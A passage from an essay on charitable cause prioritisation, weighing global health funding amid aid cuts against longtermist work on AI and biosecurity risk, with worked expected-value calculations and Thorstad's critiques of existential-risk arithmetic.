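Critics are often concerned about limits on legislators' and journalists' time or on foundations' budgets. A parliamentary committee with six days of hearings can't spend all six on both extinction and present problems, even though people can easily worry about both. A survey of the public doesn't measure these limits, and reading a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. To test the objection, researchers would have to follow what regulators and funders did as extinction became a more prominent topic,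 and separate the effect of that prominence from everything else that changed.

### What a low ranking would mean now

Global health has recently lost a lot of funding for reasons that have little to do with philosophy. Health aid reached a record $80 billion in 2021, during the pandemic, according to Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation figures in EATG's *Funding for lifesaving global health programs forecasted to reach 15-year low*. The Spokesman-Review's *Child deaths under 5 believed to be rising for first time* reported that it had fallen to $49 billion by 2024. Most of the fall from the peak therefore came before the United States dismantled its aid agency in 2025.

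The first estimates of the 2025 cuts to health aid were too high. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025) reported IHME's estimate of a 21% fall in one year, driven by a 67% cut in American funding. In October 2026, Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) put the 2025 fall at 12%, which still left health aid at its lowest level since 2012. IHME preliminarily estimates a further 5% fall in 2026. Britain made the largest cut this year, of $891 million or 37%, and the United States cut another $668 million. If the 2024 figure of $49 billion still stands, health aid is now about $41 billion, roughly half its peak.

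IHME's 2025 forecast for health aid in 2030 was $36.2 billion, as quoted in Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). That forecast predates the revision, but officials still expect a similar amount. According to UA.News' *Health assistance could fall 55% by 2030*, Bruce Aylward of the World Health Organization said in November 2026 that health aid could be 55% below its pandemic peak by 2030. That would also be about $36 billion.

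OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) projects that health aid will fall by 29–46% between 2024 and 2026, and that aid for malaria control will fall even more, by 60%. It covers only the health aid that donor governments give directly.

*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimates deaths from cuts to all development aid. The Gates Foundation's *2025 Data Sources* (2025) and Michigan Public (2025) give IHME's projections of deaths from cuts to health aid alone.

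| Scenario | Additional deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All aid keeps falling at the current rate | 9.4 million (range 6.2–12.6 million), including 2.5 million children under five | to 2030 |
| All aid falls much faster | 22.6 million (range 16.3–29.3 million), including 5.4 million children under five | to 2030 |
| Health aid stays 20% below its 2024 level | 12.5 million children | to 2045 |
| Health aid stays 30% below its 2024 level | 16 million children | to 2045 |

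On IHME's latest figures, health aid is about 16% below its 2024 level, so the third row is closer to the present situation than the fourth. According to ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute that led the study, the *Lancet Global Health* estimates are based on the relationship between aid and death rates over the past two decades. The estimates will be too high if governments in poor countries replace more of the lost money than they did in the past. Think Global Health reports that 49 of 54 African countries have raised their health spending, but in low-income countries total health spending per person has still fallen by about 3% a year since 2024.

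Early results are better than many people feared. The Global Fund, which funds much of the world's work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, says that countries kept critical services running in 2025, according to Radio Generation's *Donor retreat puts Kenya's HIV, TB and malaria gains under pressure*. The WHO estimates that tuberculosis deaths fell by 4% that year, to 1.13 million, but warned that the effects of aid cuts may come later, according to UA.News' *2025年全球结核病发病率下降1.6%*. Devex's *Child deaths rise in historic reversal, Gates Foundation reveals* reports that the foundation expected deaths of children under five to rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025. The foundation assumed that health aid would fall by 27%, more than twice the fall IHME now estimates, so the real increase may have been smaller.

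A longtermist has no reason to welcome these cuts. Britain said its cuts would pay for defence, and a donor who ranks AI safety above malaria control gains nothing when a government moves money from malaria control to something other than AI safety.

Her ranking matters more for new money. CGD expects people made rich by the AI boom to give between $37 billion and $100 billion a year over the next few years, which could match or exceed all of today's health aid. If those donors count 10¹⁴ future lives and take the calculation literally, they should prefer reducing extinction risk by one in 10 million to preventing all 9.4 million deaths in the table's first row. If they count only people alive today, the reduction would have to be at least one in 870 to match preventing those deaths.

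## The case for dividing money among causes

So far the donor has put her whole budget into whichever cause does the most good per dollar. Large foundations usually fund several causes at once, and some defend this practice even when a calculation strongly favours one.

### Diminishing returns

The simplest reason to divide a budget is that the best opportunities run out. The first million dollars pays for a cause's most promising projects, and the thousandth million pays for weaker ones. In a common model, the good done is a weight, which reflects how important and tractable the cause is, times the logarithm of spending. Each doubling of the money then adds the same amount of good, and the value of one more dollar is

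weight ÷ money already spent

A donor does best by moving money around until the last dollar does equal good in every cause. That happens when spending is proportional to the weights. With $1 billion and two causes, the split looks like this:

| Ratio of weights | Stronger cause gets | Weaker cause gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 91% | $91 million |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | $1 million |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | $1,000 |

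In the last row, the weaker cause gets less than GiveWell needs to save one life.

We can apply the formula to the billion-dollar example by using lives saved per dollar as the weights, which assumes that both causes start from the same level of spending. If only people alive today count, bednets should get 69% of the money when the risk of extinction is 0.1% and 4% when it is 5%. If we also count 10¹⁴ future lives, bednets should get about $180,000, enough to save 33 people.

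In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a similar argument with a rougher rule. It guessed that in a field such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten causes, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Putting all the money into the best one does 10 units of good, while an even split does 14. If the rule holds at every scale, the ideal split puts a little over half the money into the best cause and does almost 16 units.

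But if the best cause is 1,000 times as good as the others, concentrating the money produces 2,000 units of good, while an even split produces 1,009. Open Philanthropy accepted that its argument works only when the causes have reasonably similar expected value. Someone who accepts the longtermist ratios therefore needs another reason to keep funding bednets.

### When moral views share no scale

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* bases the case for dividing money among causes on moral uncertainty. It defines a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs about what matters and how to achieve it. Worldview diversification means dividing resources among several worldviews instead of backing the one with the highest expected value.

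Causes are hard to compare when two moral views disagree about what to count. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that $100 could either give one person another year of life through malaria nets or pay for campaigns against cages that did as much good for hens as 10,000 extra years of hen life. The campaigns are 10,000 times better if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, but worthless if hens don't matter at all.

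If a donor averages over the two views, as she would over two estimates of a risk, the result depends on the unit she uses. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a human year is worth one hen year or a million. Measured in human years, $100 of nets is worth 1 and $100 of campaigns is worth either 10,000 or 0.01, an average of about 5,000, so the campaigns look far better. Measured in hen years, the campaigns are worth 10,000 and the nets are worth either 1 or a million, an average of about 500,000, so the nets look 50 times better. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and neither moral view gives a reason to choose one unit over the other.

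The same difficulty arises between longtermism and some of its rivals. A longtermist adds up expected lives, whereas a contractualist compares individual claims, as anti-aggregationists do, because she thinks an act is right if we can justify it to each person it affects. According to Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, contractualism favours the surest global health programmes over work on existential risk, even if that work has a higher expected value. Raising the estimate of lives at stake from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ doesn't make any one person's claim stronger.

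Coefficient Giving acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether moral views lack a common scale. The argument also justifies only part of the practice, because worldviews mix moral beliefs with factual ones. Two people who agree that all lives count equally may disagree about whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 5%. Because they share a scale, a donor torn between them can average their estimates. Factual doubt about AI risk is therefore a reason to lower the expected value of work on it, but not to guarantee malaria a share of the money.

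### Buckets and parliaments

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, turned the idea into a procedure in *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*. The foundation planned to divide its money into buckets, one for each worldview it found plausible, and to imagine that each bucket belonged to a different person, who would spend it however she thought best.

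Suppose a donor has $1 billion, and puts 60% confidence in a view that counts only people alive today and 40% in strong longtermism. If she divides the money in proportion to her confidence, $600 million goes to nets and saves about 109,000 people. The other $400 million goes to the AI programme and, on the cautious AI figures, lowers the chance of extinction by one in 250,000. Raising the number of future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ doesn't change the split, because it depends only on her confidence in each view.

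In 2009, Bostrom described a more flexible version, developed with Ord. In their moral parliament, each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the donor's confidence in it. The delegates bargain over what to do and then vote. The proposal with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as if each proposal's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes. This is meant to stop a 60% majority from ignoring everyone else.

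Bargaining can find compromises that separate buckets would miss. Suppose a pandemic programme is 90% as good as nets by the first view's standard and 90% as good as AI work by the longtermist standard. Ignoring any good that each bucket does by the other view's standard, separate buckets achieve 60% of what the whole budget could by the first standard and 40% by the longtermist one. Spending both buckets on the pandemic programme would achieve 90% by each standard.

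Even a donor with strong opinions can have reason to accept a deal like this. Open Philanthropy describes people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. Suppose there are ten, each equally likely to get the whole fortune, and a tenth of the fortune does half as much good as all of it. Without a deal, each has a one in ten chance of seeing her own cause fully funded. An equal split guarantees her half that result, which is five times better on average. Each person measures her gain by her own standard, so she gains from the deal even if she thinks her cause is a million times more important than the rest.

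The obvious objection is that the shares are arbitrary. Surveys and past accidents can inform an estimate of AI risk, but it is unclear what could show that strong longtermism deserves 40% confidence rather than 10%. The list of worldviews is also a choice. Good Ventures described three buckets, and Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. If every worldview got an equal share, adding the fourth would cut the share for catastrophic risks from a third to a quarter, even if nobody had learned anything new about those risks. Open Philanthropy never proposed equal shares, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula.

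A defender can answer that giving one cause 100% is also a choice of shares, and a more extreme one. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to back a single moral view without being sure of it. But it doesn't help a donor decide whether AI work should get 20% or 80%, a difference of $600 million on a billion-dollar budget.

### What a cross-cause model can settle

Within a single moral view, a donor can still compare causes by calculation. Rethink Priorities built a cost-effectiveness model that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the model returns a range of results. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about the research behind the model, Clatterbuck (2024) explained that an estimate for an existential risk project requires the cost, the inputs that Duffy varied in her common-sense case,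 the length of the future if humanity survives, and the value of each year in it. For animals, the model also requires a welfare range, an estimate of how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be compared with a person's.

The chance of doing harm can greatly reduce a project's expected benefit. In one scenario from the talk, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the project's expected benefit is only 2% of what it would be if success were certain (0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45)). If the harm would be half as large as the benefit, the figure is 6.5%.

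Duffy's comparison covers only a few generations, and Rethink Priorities concludes from it that existential risk work is probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. Campaigns for hens can be more cost-effective than either. A longer horizon can change the result enormously. Arvo Muñoz Morán, also at Rethink Priorities, combined several paths for future risk with several for future growth. If the risk soon falls to a low level and value grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as if both stay constant. Rethink Priorities concludes that existential risk work has astronomical value only under a few sets of assumptions, and that it is hard to be confident in any of them.

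The billion-dollar example is much simpler than these models, but it is just as sensitive. The table shows how many times as many lives the AI programme saves as nets do, if the programme removes a hundredth of the risk, ten billion people are born each century and no other catastrophe intervenes:

| Who counts | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.45 | 22 |
| Also those born in the next century | 1 | 50 |
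| Also those born in the next 10 centuries | 6 | 300 |
| Also those born in the next 10,000 centuries | 5,500 | 270,000 |

At the lower risk, the two options are equal over a one-century horizon. A donor who is unsure which horizon to use because she doubts humanity will last that long can average over the rows. If she is unsure whether people born in the year 3000 count, she again has to choose between moral views. Decision rules that penalise risk also change the ranking, though not always in the same direction.

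### Are there few good longtermist opportunities or many?

The ratios in the table apply to the next dollar spent. How much more to spend after that depends on how quickly longtermists run out of good projects. Greaves and Tarsney think the usual argument for longtermism supports only a minimal version, in which key decision-makers should put significantly more resources into reducing risks from technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. That might take less than 2% of world GDP. Under expansive longtermism, there are many ways to improve the far future, and spending on them would still do more good than spending on present-day benefits even if society already devoted more than half of its income to them.

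They find some promising options outside direct work on these risks. A foundation could invest its money for decades or centuries and let later donors spend it, and governments could prepare for the settlement of space. They are unconvinced by the case for faster economic growth, because growth on Earth may only bring humanity sooner to a level it would have reached anyway. The drawback of trying to permanently improve values or political institutions is that huge numbers of people have pushed in competing directions for thousands of years.

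Greaves and Tarsney also use logarithmic returns to work out how much the world should spend. They assume that it spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its GDP, on existential risk. They compare the next dollar with a dollar given to someone who lives on $500 a year:

- If the dollar for existential risk does 10 times as much good, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world GDP.
- If it does 10,000 times as much, the best level is about 71%, which leaves some $3,570 a year for each person to live on.

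A tenfold advantage justifies little spending on existential risk here because it comes mostly from how little is already spent. Giving everyone $500 a year would take 4% of world GDP, which is 4,000 times the assumed world spending on existential risk. If the next dollar for existential risk does only ten times as much good as one for consumption at those levels of spending, the weight on existential risk is 1/400 of the weight on consumption. The 91% in the earlier table came from a tenfold difference in the weights themselves.

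Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists put the advantage at 10 to 1 or less and others at 10,000 to 1 or more, and they think reasonable people could hold either view. They doubt that it would be best for society to spend everything beyond basic needs on safety research. After a modest investment in targeted work, the best remaining ways to reduce risk may be things like good government and better education, which people would want for their own sake.

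### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018 that it would probably recommend at least half of all available capital for longtermist work. The amounts have since grown a great deal. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts that year's commitments at $351 million for AI safety and $65 million for biosecurity, or $416 million together. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives a total of over $400 million for people and farm animals. These figures don't add up to the full $1 billion, but they suggest that the two groups of causes received about the same amount.

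Both have expanded sharply this year. In September, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. In July, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from the $175 million planned in December 2025, in what it calls a one-off surge. A funder that believed AI work was 5,500 times better than bednets, and counted only expected lives, would not divide its money this way.

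Calculation does play a large part within global health. Coefficient Giving tries to make the last dollar do equal good in each programme, and it measures its minimum standard as a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The surge lowered that standard from about 2,000 times to about 1,000 times, which is equivalent to a year of healthy life for $100.

The surge also gives a rough test of how fast returns diminish. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts the organisation's 2025 grants at $418 million. If returns were logarithmic, an increase to the roughly $1 billion GiveWell expects this year would cut the value of the last dollar by almost 60%. GiveWell has so far lowered its standard by 25%, from 8 to 6 in its units. On Coefficient Giving's figures, the two organisations' standards would be equal at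 about 4.5, a fall of 44%. Returns in global health therefore seem to diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns would, although aid cuts may have opened up good opportunities in the meantime.

People at Coefficient Giving disagree about how much value diversification adds. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), chief executive Alexander Berger sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants because they balance riskier ones. His co-author Otis Reid thinks cost-effectiveness estimates already capture most of that value.

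### Advice for people with one career

Careers are harder to divide than budgets, so 80,000 Hours ranks problems for people choosing one to work on. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the organization's priorities have changed since 2009. The organization started with global poverty, then looked into factory farming, which affects far more individuals and gets far less money, and later turned to existential risks. It now puts risks from advanced AI at the top, including loss of control over AI systems and dictators using them to concentrate power. It estimates that only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control.

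Large funders can diversify even if small donors do not. Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors, or those with strong convictions, can sensibly stay within one area. A $5,500 gift is too small to exhaust the best opportunities in any field, so diminishing returns give the donor no reason to split it. If she wants the world's spending to reflect several moral views, she can support whichever view she thinks others are neglecting.

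### Money from the AI boom

Founders and staff of AI companies may soon have far more to give away than Coefficient Giving does, up to $100 billion a year by CGD's estimate. CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) includes proposals to spend it on vaccines, care for mothers and newborns, and education.

The sum is very uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) bases its forecast for health and wellbeing on the value of some extremely volatile assets, the share of them that owners will give away soon, and the share of those gifts that will go to this kind of work. Coefficient Giving has decided to spend more now anyway because new organisations need time to grow before they can use large donations. It adds that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that health aid becomes less necessary. Someone who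 expects such AI soon and has set money aside for global health therefore has a reason to spend it quickly.

Other people worry that too few people will make the decisions. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a forum essay from July, argues that many charities depend so heavily on one funder that a single programme officer can virtually decide whether they survive. In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, the head of a charity that GiveWell funds worries that one mistaken method could spread through the whole field. In the discussion *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, one contributor suggested funding rival charity evaluators and research on other ways to measure wellbeing. These arguments favour several independent funders, even if they all share a moral view, because the funders could catch one another's errors.

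AI safety may also have too few people to use the money. Spending $25 billion a year on alignment and control would come to $25 million for each person now working on them. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity already have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own grantmaking. For the next few years, a new donor who ranks AI first may have to spend much of her money on training people and starting organisations, invest it for later, or give some of it to causes that can use it now.

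## How many future lives are really at stake

Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of future people is 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth. On that estimate, the billion-dollar programme saves lives at $1 each. Thorstad thinks even this estimate is far too high. He accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions for the sake of argument, including that it is good to add happy people to the world, and checks only their arithmetic.

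In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" (*Ethics*, 2024), David Thorstad argues that people who estimate the value of reducing existential risk make three mistakes. They add up risk over the whole future, although people today can affect only the next century or so. They ignore the dangers that remain after we reduce one. And they assume that the population will stay about as large as the available resources can support.

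### Surviving for a billion years

Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives assumes a population of one billion people for a billion years. For that to happen, humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row.

Period risk is the chance of extinction in a single century. Cumulative risk is the chance that extinction happens at some point over many centuries. With a constant period risk, the two are related by

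1 − cumulative risk = (1 − period risk)^(number of centuries)

For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk per century must be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's working paper gives 1.6, which looks like a slip). Ord's estimate for this century is one in six, about 90,000 times higher. So a seemingly negligible cut in cumulative risk would require an enormous fall in the risk per century, and every later generation would have to keep it that low.

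Later generations may not cooperate in keeping risk low. If ours runs a 10% risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million. Each would have to make all the sacrifices its own precautions required, while most of the benefit went to people not yet born, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless.

Bostrom's calculation can still be right if later centuries are almost perfectly safe. Surviving this century would then secure nearly the whole future, and lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million would be worth about 100 million lives. The dispute is therefore about how dangerous later centuries will be.

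### The dangers that remain

Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, has the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and v lives in each century that humanity survives. If we get through this century, we have v lives. We then have a 1 − r chance of surviving the next century and getting v more, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving the one after that, and so on. The expected total is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r

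That is five centuries' worth of lives if the risk is 20%, and a hundred centuries' worth if it is 1%. A programme that lowers this century's risk by f, in absolute terms, raises the chance of this total by f, so it saves f × v ÷ r lives in expectation.

In the billion-dollar example, f is one in 100,000. With ten billion lives a century, the results are:

| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Cost per life saved |
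|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | $100 |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | $10 |
| 0.01% | 100 trillion | $1 |

The last row matches Greaves and MacAskill's Earthbound estimate of 10¹⁴ lives. Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 per century. The Earthbound estimate is therefore about right if humanity eliminates all the risks it creates.

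If the risk stays constant at 20%, the programme's advantage over bednets falls from 5,500 times to less than three times. It keeps an advantage because 50 billion people is about six times the number alive today.

Thorstad concludes from the formula that the more dangerous longtermists think the world is, the less they should expect to gain from lowering this century's risk by a given amount. This is surprising because people usually argue for work on preventing extinction by saying that the risk is high, which in this model weakens their case.

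But this holds only for absolute reductions. If $1 billion instead removes a hundredth of the existing risk, a higher risk means a larger absolute reduction, which exactly offsets the shorter expected future. The money then saves 100 million expected lives, at $10 each, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%.

Pessimism about AI can even strengthen the case for AI work. Suppose other dangers add up to 1% a century and the programme removes a hundredth of the AI risk. Saving a life then costs about $110 if the AI risk is 0.1% a century, and about $11 if it is 10%. On these assumptions, pessimism weakens the case for AI work only when it is about other dangers.

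The model also treats a century in the distant future as worth no more than this one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the value of a century grow with the square of time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%. The figure is higher when risk is lower because humanity is more likely to survive into the later, more valuable centuries.

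If humanity could settle space, background risk would keep the expected number of future lives small only if expansion were also slow. By Newberry's figures, the Solar System could support 10¹⁹ lives a century. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity would fill it, given enough time, and that the risk stays at 20% a century throughout. If filling it takes a thousand years, space settlement adds several quadrillion (10¹⁵) expected lives, far more than the Earthbound estimate. If filling it takes ten thousand years, settlement adds about ten million.

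### Biosecurity recalculated

Thorstad applies these corrections to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for the $250 billion pandemic programme, which removes 1% of the risk. They assume that 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake. Thorstad adds background risk and assumes that the programme lowers the risk only in this century. The table shows the cost per year of life saved, recomputed from his formulas because a few of his printed figures contain slips:

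| Chance of an extinction-level pandemic per century | Original estimate | Total risk of 20% a century | Total risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,100 | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $63,000 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |

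In the last column, the pandemic risk in the first row stops at 1 in 100, since it can't exceed the total risk.

Only one corrected estimate still compares well with Thorstad's global health benchmark of $100 per year of life, and it comes from the method that Greaves and MacAskill dropped as flawed. At a total risk of 1%, nearly all of the increase in cost comes from limiting the programme's effect to this century. If the programme lowered pandemic risk by 1% in every century, the costs would be almost the same as in the original estimate.

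The result also depends on the programme's very high price. If a more targeted programme removed the same 1% for $1 billion, every figure would be 250 times lower, and most of those in the last column would be lower than the figure for global health.

### A shrinking population

Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that fertility rates already normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster, and to lower levels, than most people realise. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3 in 2022. The 2022 figure was 1.8 in the United States, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea. A population needs about 2.1 to hold steady.

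Thorstad reports that Spears and Geruso project only 20 to 30 billion more births, ever, if the world average settles at 1.66 children per woman, even without a catastrophe. A rough calculation gives a similar number. At that rate, each generation is about four-fifths as large as the one before, so all future generations add up to about five times the first. At today's 130 million births a year, a 30-year generation is about four billion people, so the total is about 20 billion. With 1.8 children per woman, the projected total is still only about 30 billion.

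With 30 billion future lives at stake, the billion-dollar programme saves a life for about $3,300. Adding the 8.2 billion people alive now lowers that to $2,600. Both are below the $5,500 for nets, but a donor who thinks the money would do half as much as the example assumes would have little or no reason to prefer AI work.

The projection doesn't depend much on whether fertility settles at 1.6 or 1.8, but it depends completely on fertility staying low. If fertility returned to replacement level and stayed there, births would continue for as long as humanity survived. Spears and Geruso, in a passage Karpf quotes in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, say they are sure the population will shrink exponentially if birth rates fall below two and stay there, but they are less sure that rates will stay there.

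Some people expect communities with large families to make up a growing share of humanity until the decline reverses. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in those communities, that children often don't copy their parents' family size, and that the process would take many centuries. Others hope technology will help by making it easier to raise children, but birth rates fell while washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment spread and working hours in many countries nearly halved.

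These are good reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but they are much weaker evidence about the next million years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the population eventually stabilises at a tenth of the Earthbound figure, with a billion births a century, and lasts a million years. That chance alone would add 100 billion expected lives, more than three times the projection.

Spears and Geruso want longtermists to treat depopulation as a threat too, though they don't conclude that extinction matters less. A passage from their chapter, included on the forum page *Depopulation and longtermism*, describes a decline to a few hundred million people over several centuries, after which a fairly small disaster might end humanity's prospects. A smaller population would also find it harder to pay for large safety projects, according to the forum question *How do longtermists respond to “With a Whimper”*.

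A shrinking population also supports Alexandrie and Eden's doubts about treating extinction as a special case. If fertility stays at 1.66 whatever happens, a war that kills half of humanity also halves the number of future births, so it is half as bad as extinction. These limits might not apply to digital minds, because someone could design them to multiply. Thorstad thinks the very large population estimates may therefore depend on digital minds even more than longtermists realise.

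### Settling the galaxy more slowly

Thorstad also tests a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In it, humanity begins to settle the stars in a thousand years and expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each settled star adds 5% as much value per year as Earth does now.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One gives people today 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and it does more good if the risk of extinction after that is below about 1.34% a century.

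Thorstad doubts that settlers would move on as soon as they arrived. He assumes a colony takes a thousand years to become crowded enough that people want to leave, and that the next star is five light-years away. The frontier then advances at 0.5% of the speed of light, and the threshold drops to 0.145% a century. When expansion is 20 times slower, humanity has settled 8,000 times fewer stars at any given date. The threshold falls only about ninefold, because a civilisation that lasts nine times as long has time to make up the difference.

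Both thresholds are demanding mainly because Tarsney assumes that spending has so little effect on the chance of survival. The figures imply that $1 million raises that chance by about two in 100 trillion. The billion-dollar example assumes an increase of one in 100 million for each $1 million, which is 500,000 times as large. With an effect of that size, spending on survival would beat the certain benefit even if the risk were far higher.

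### If the danger passes

Longtermists tend to accept the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. The astronomer Carl Sagan described this period as a stage that many civilisations might go through, in which they discover technologies powerful enough to destroy themselves and then either learn to control those technologies or die out.

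The value of reducing risk now depends on how long the dangerous stage lasts. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, should do a great deal to get through it. If she faces the same danger every day for a year, she will almost certainly die even if she eliminates today's risk, so she has more reason to enjoy today than to spend it trying to stay safe.

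Thorstad's formula for the time of perils can be applied to the billion-dollar example. The table gives the cost per life saved if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period, which includes this century, and then falls to a lower level for good:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | $120 | $12 | $1.25 |
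| 5 centuries | $230 | $24 | $2.40 |
| 10 centuries | $560 | $72 | $7.40 |
| 20 centuries | $1,570 | $520 | $67 |
| 50 centuries | $2,000 | $1,990 | $1,930 |

If the danger passes within two centuries and the later risk is very low, the price is almost back to the $1 that Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the safe future hardly affects the price, because humanity has about a one in 56,000 chance of reaching it even after surviving this century.

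The hypothesis can affect a donor's decision even if she thinks it is unlikely. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever make itself almost perfectly safe and, if it could, a 10% chance that it would do so before something else destroyed it. She then gives a 1% chance to the future with 10¹⁴ lives. That possibility alone is worth a trillion expected lives, and on that figure the programme costs $100 per expected life saved.

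Thorstad's models give such low values partly because they treat the later risk as known. If a donor averages over several possible levels of risk instead, most of the expected future lives come from the lowest levels, because the expected number of lives is much larger when the risk is low. To cancel this effect, she would have to think a future a thousand times longer was at least a thousand times less likely, and there is no obvious reason why the probability should fall as fast as the length grows.

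The reply, though, adds an assumption to the longtermists' argument, which originally required only a dangerous technology and a large future. It now also requires a way to make all later centuries safe, and readers who find that far-fetched have less reason to accept the argument than before. How much weight to give a 1% chance, or a much smaller one, is a separate question about decisions under uncertainty.

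### Why would the risk fall?

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a safe period and finds none strong enough to support the very large drop in risk that pessimists need. A drop from 20% a century to 0.01%, for example, is a 2,000-fold reduction.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord lists patience and unity among the virtues that a whole civilisation might acquire. Thorstad tests this hope by considering unity. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does. Even for a country with 5% of the world's people, the factor would be only 20. Taking extinction 20 times as seriously would be a large change, but still far too small. Political reforms could make governments more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient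 than they were.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has several doubts. Consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas most of the danger from AI and engineered viruses comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. And Aschenbrenner assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

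The third hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's estimates natural risks make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. A colony on Mars would be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence. Colonies around distant stars might be safer but would take thousands of years to build.

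### Would well-aligned AI end the danger?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad leaves aside the argument that many people who work on AI risk find most convincing. If we build advanced AI that reliably does what people want, it could detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival system. It might also help civilisation spread beyond the Earth. On this view, AI is the main danger this century and also the way to make all later centuries safe.

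In Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard splits the argument into 18 premises. Six say that the risk is high now but won't destroy us before aligned AI arrives. Five say that aligned AI would lower the risk and keep it low, five that the resulting future would be large and good, and two concern moral theory. The five about lowering the risk are:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
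- It also prevents misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls it.
- No unknown danger catches us out.

Each is open to doubt. Attackers may have a lasting advantage over defenders in biology, in which case safety might require more surveillance than people would accept. AI could speed up arms races and make a war between great powers harder to prevent. An AI system that obeys its owners is still dangerous if its owners are. Researchers have had little chance to study whether an AI system's goals would survive thousands of years of upgrades and replacements.

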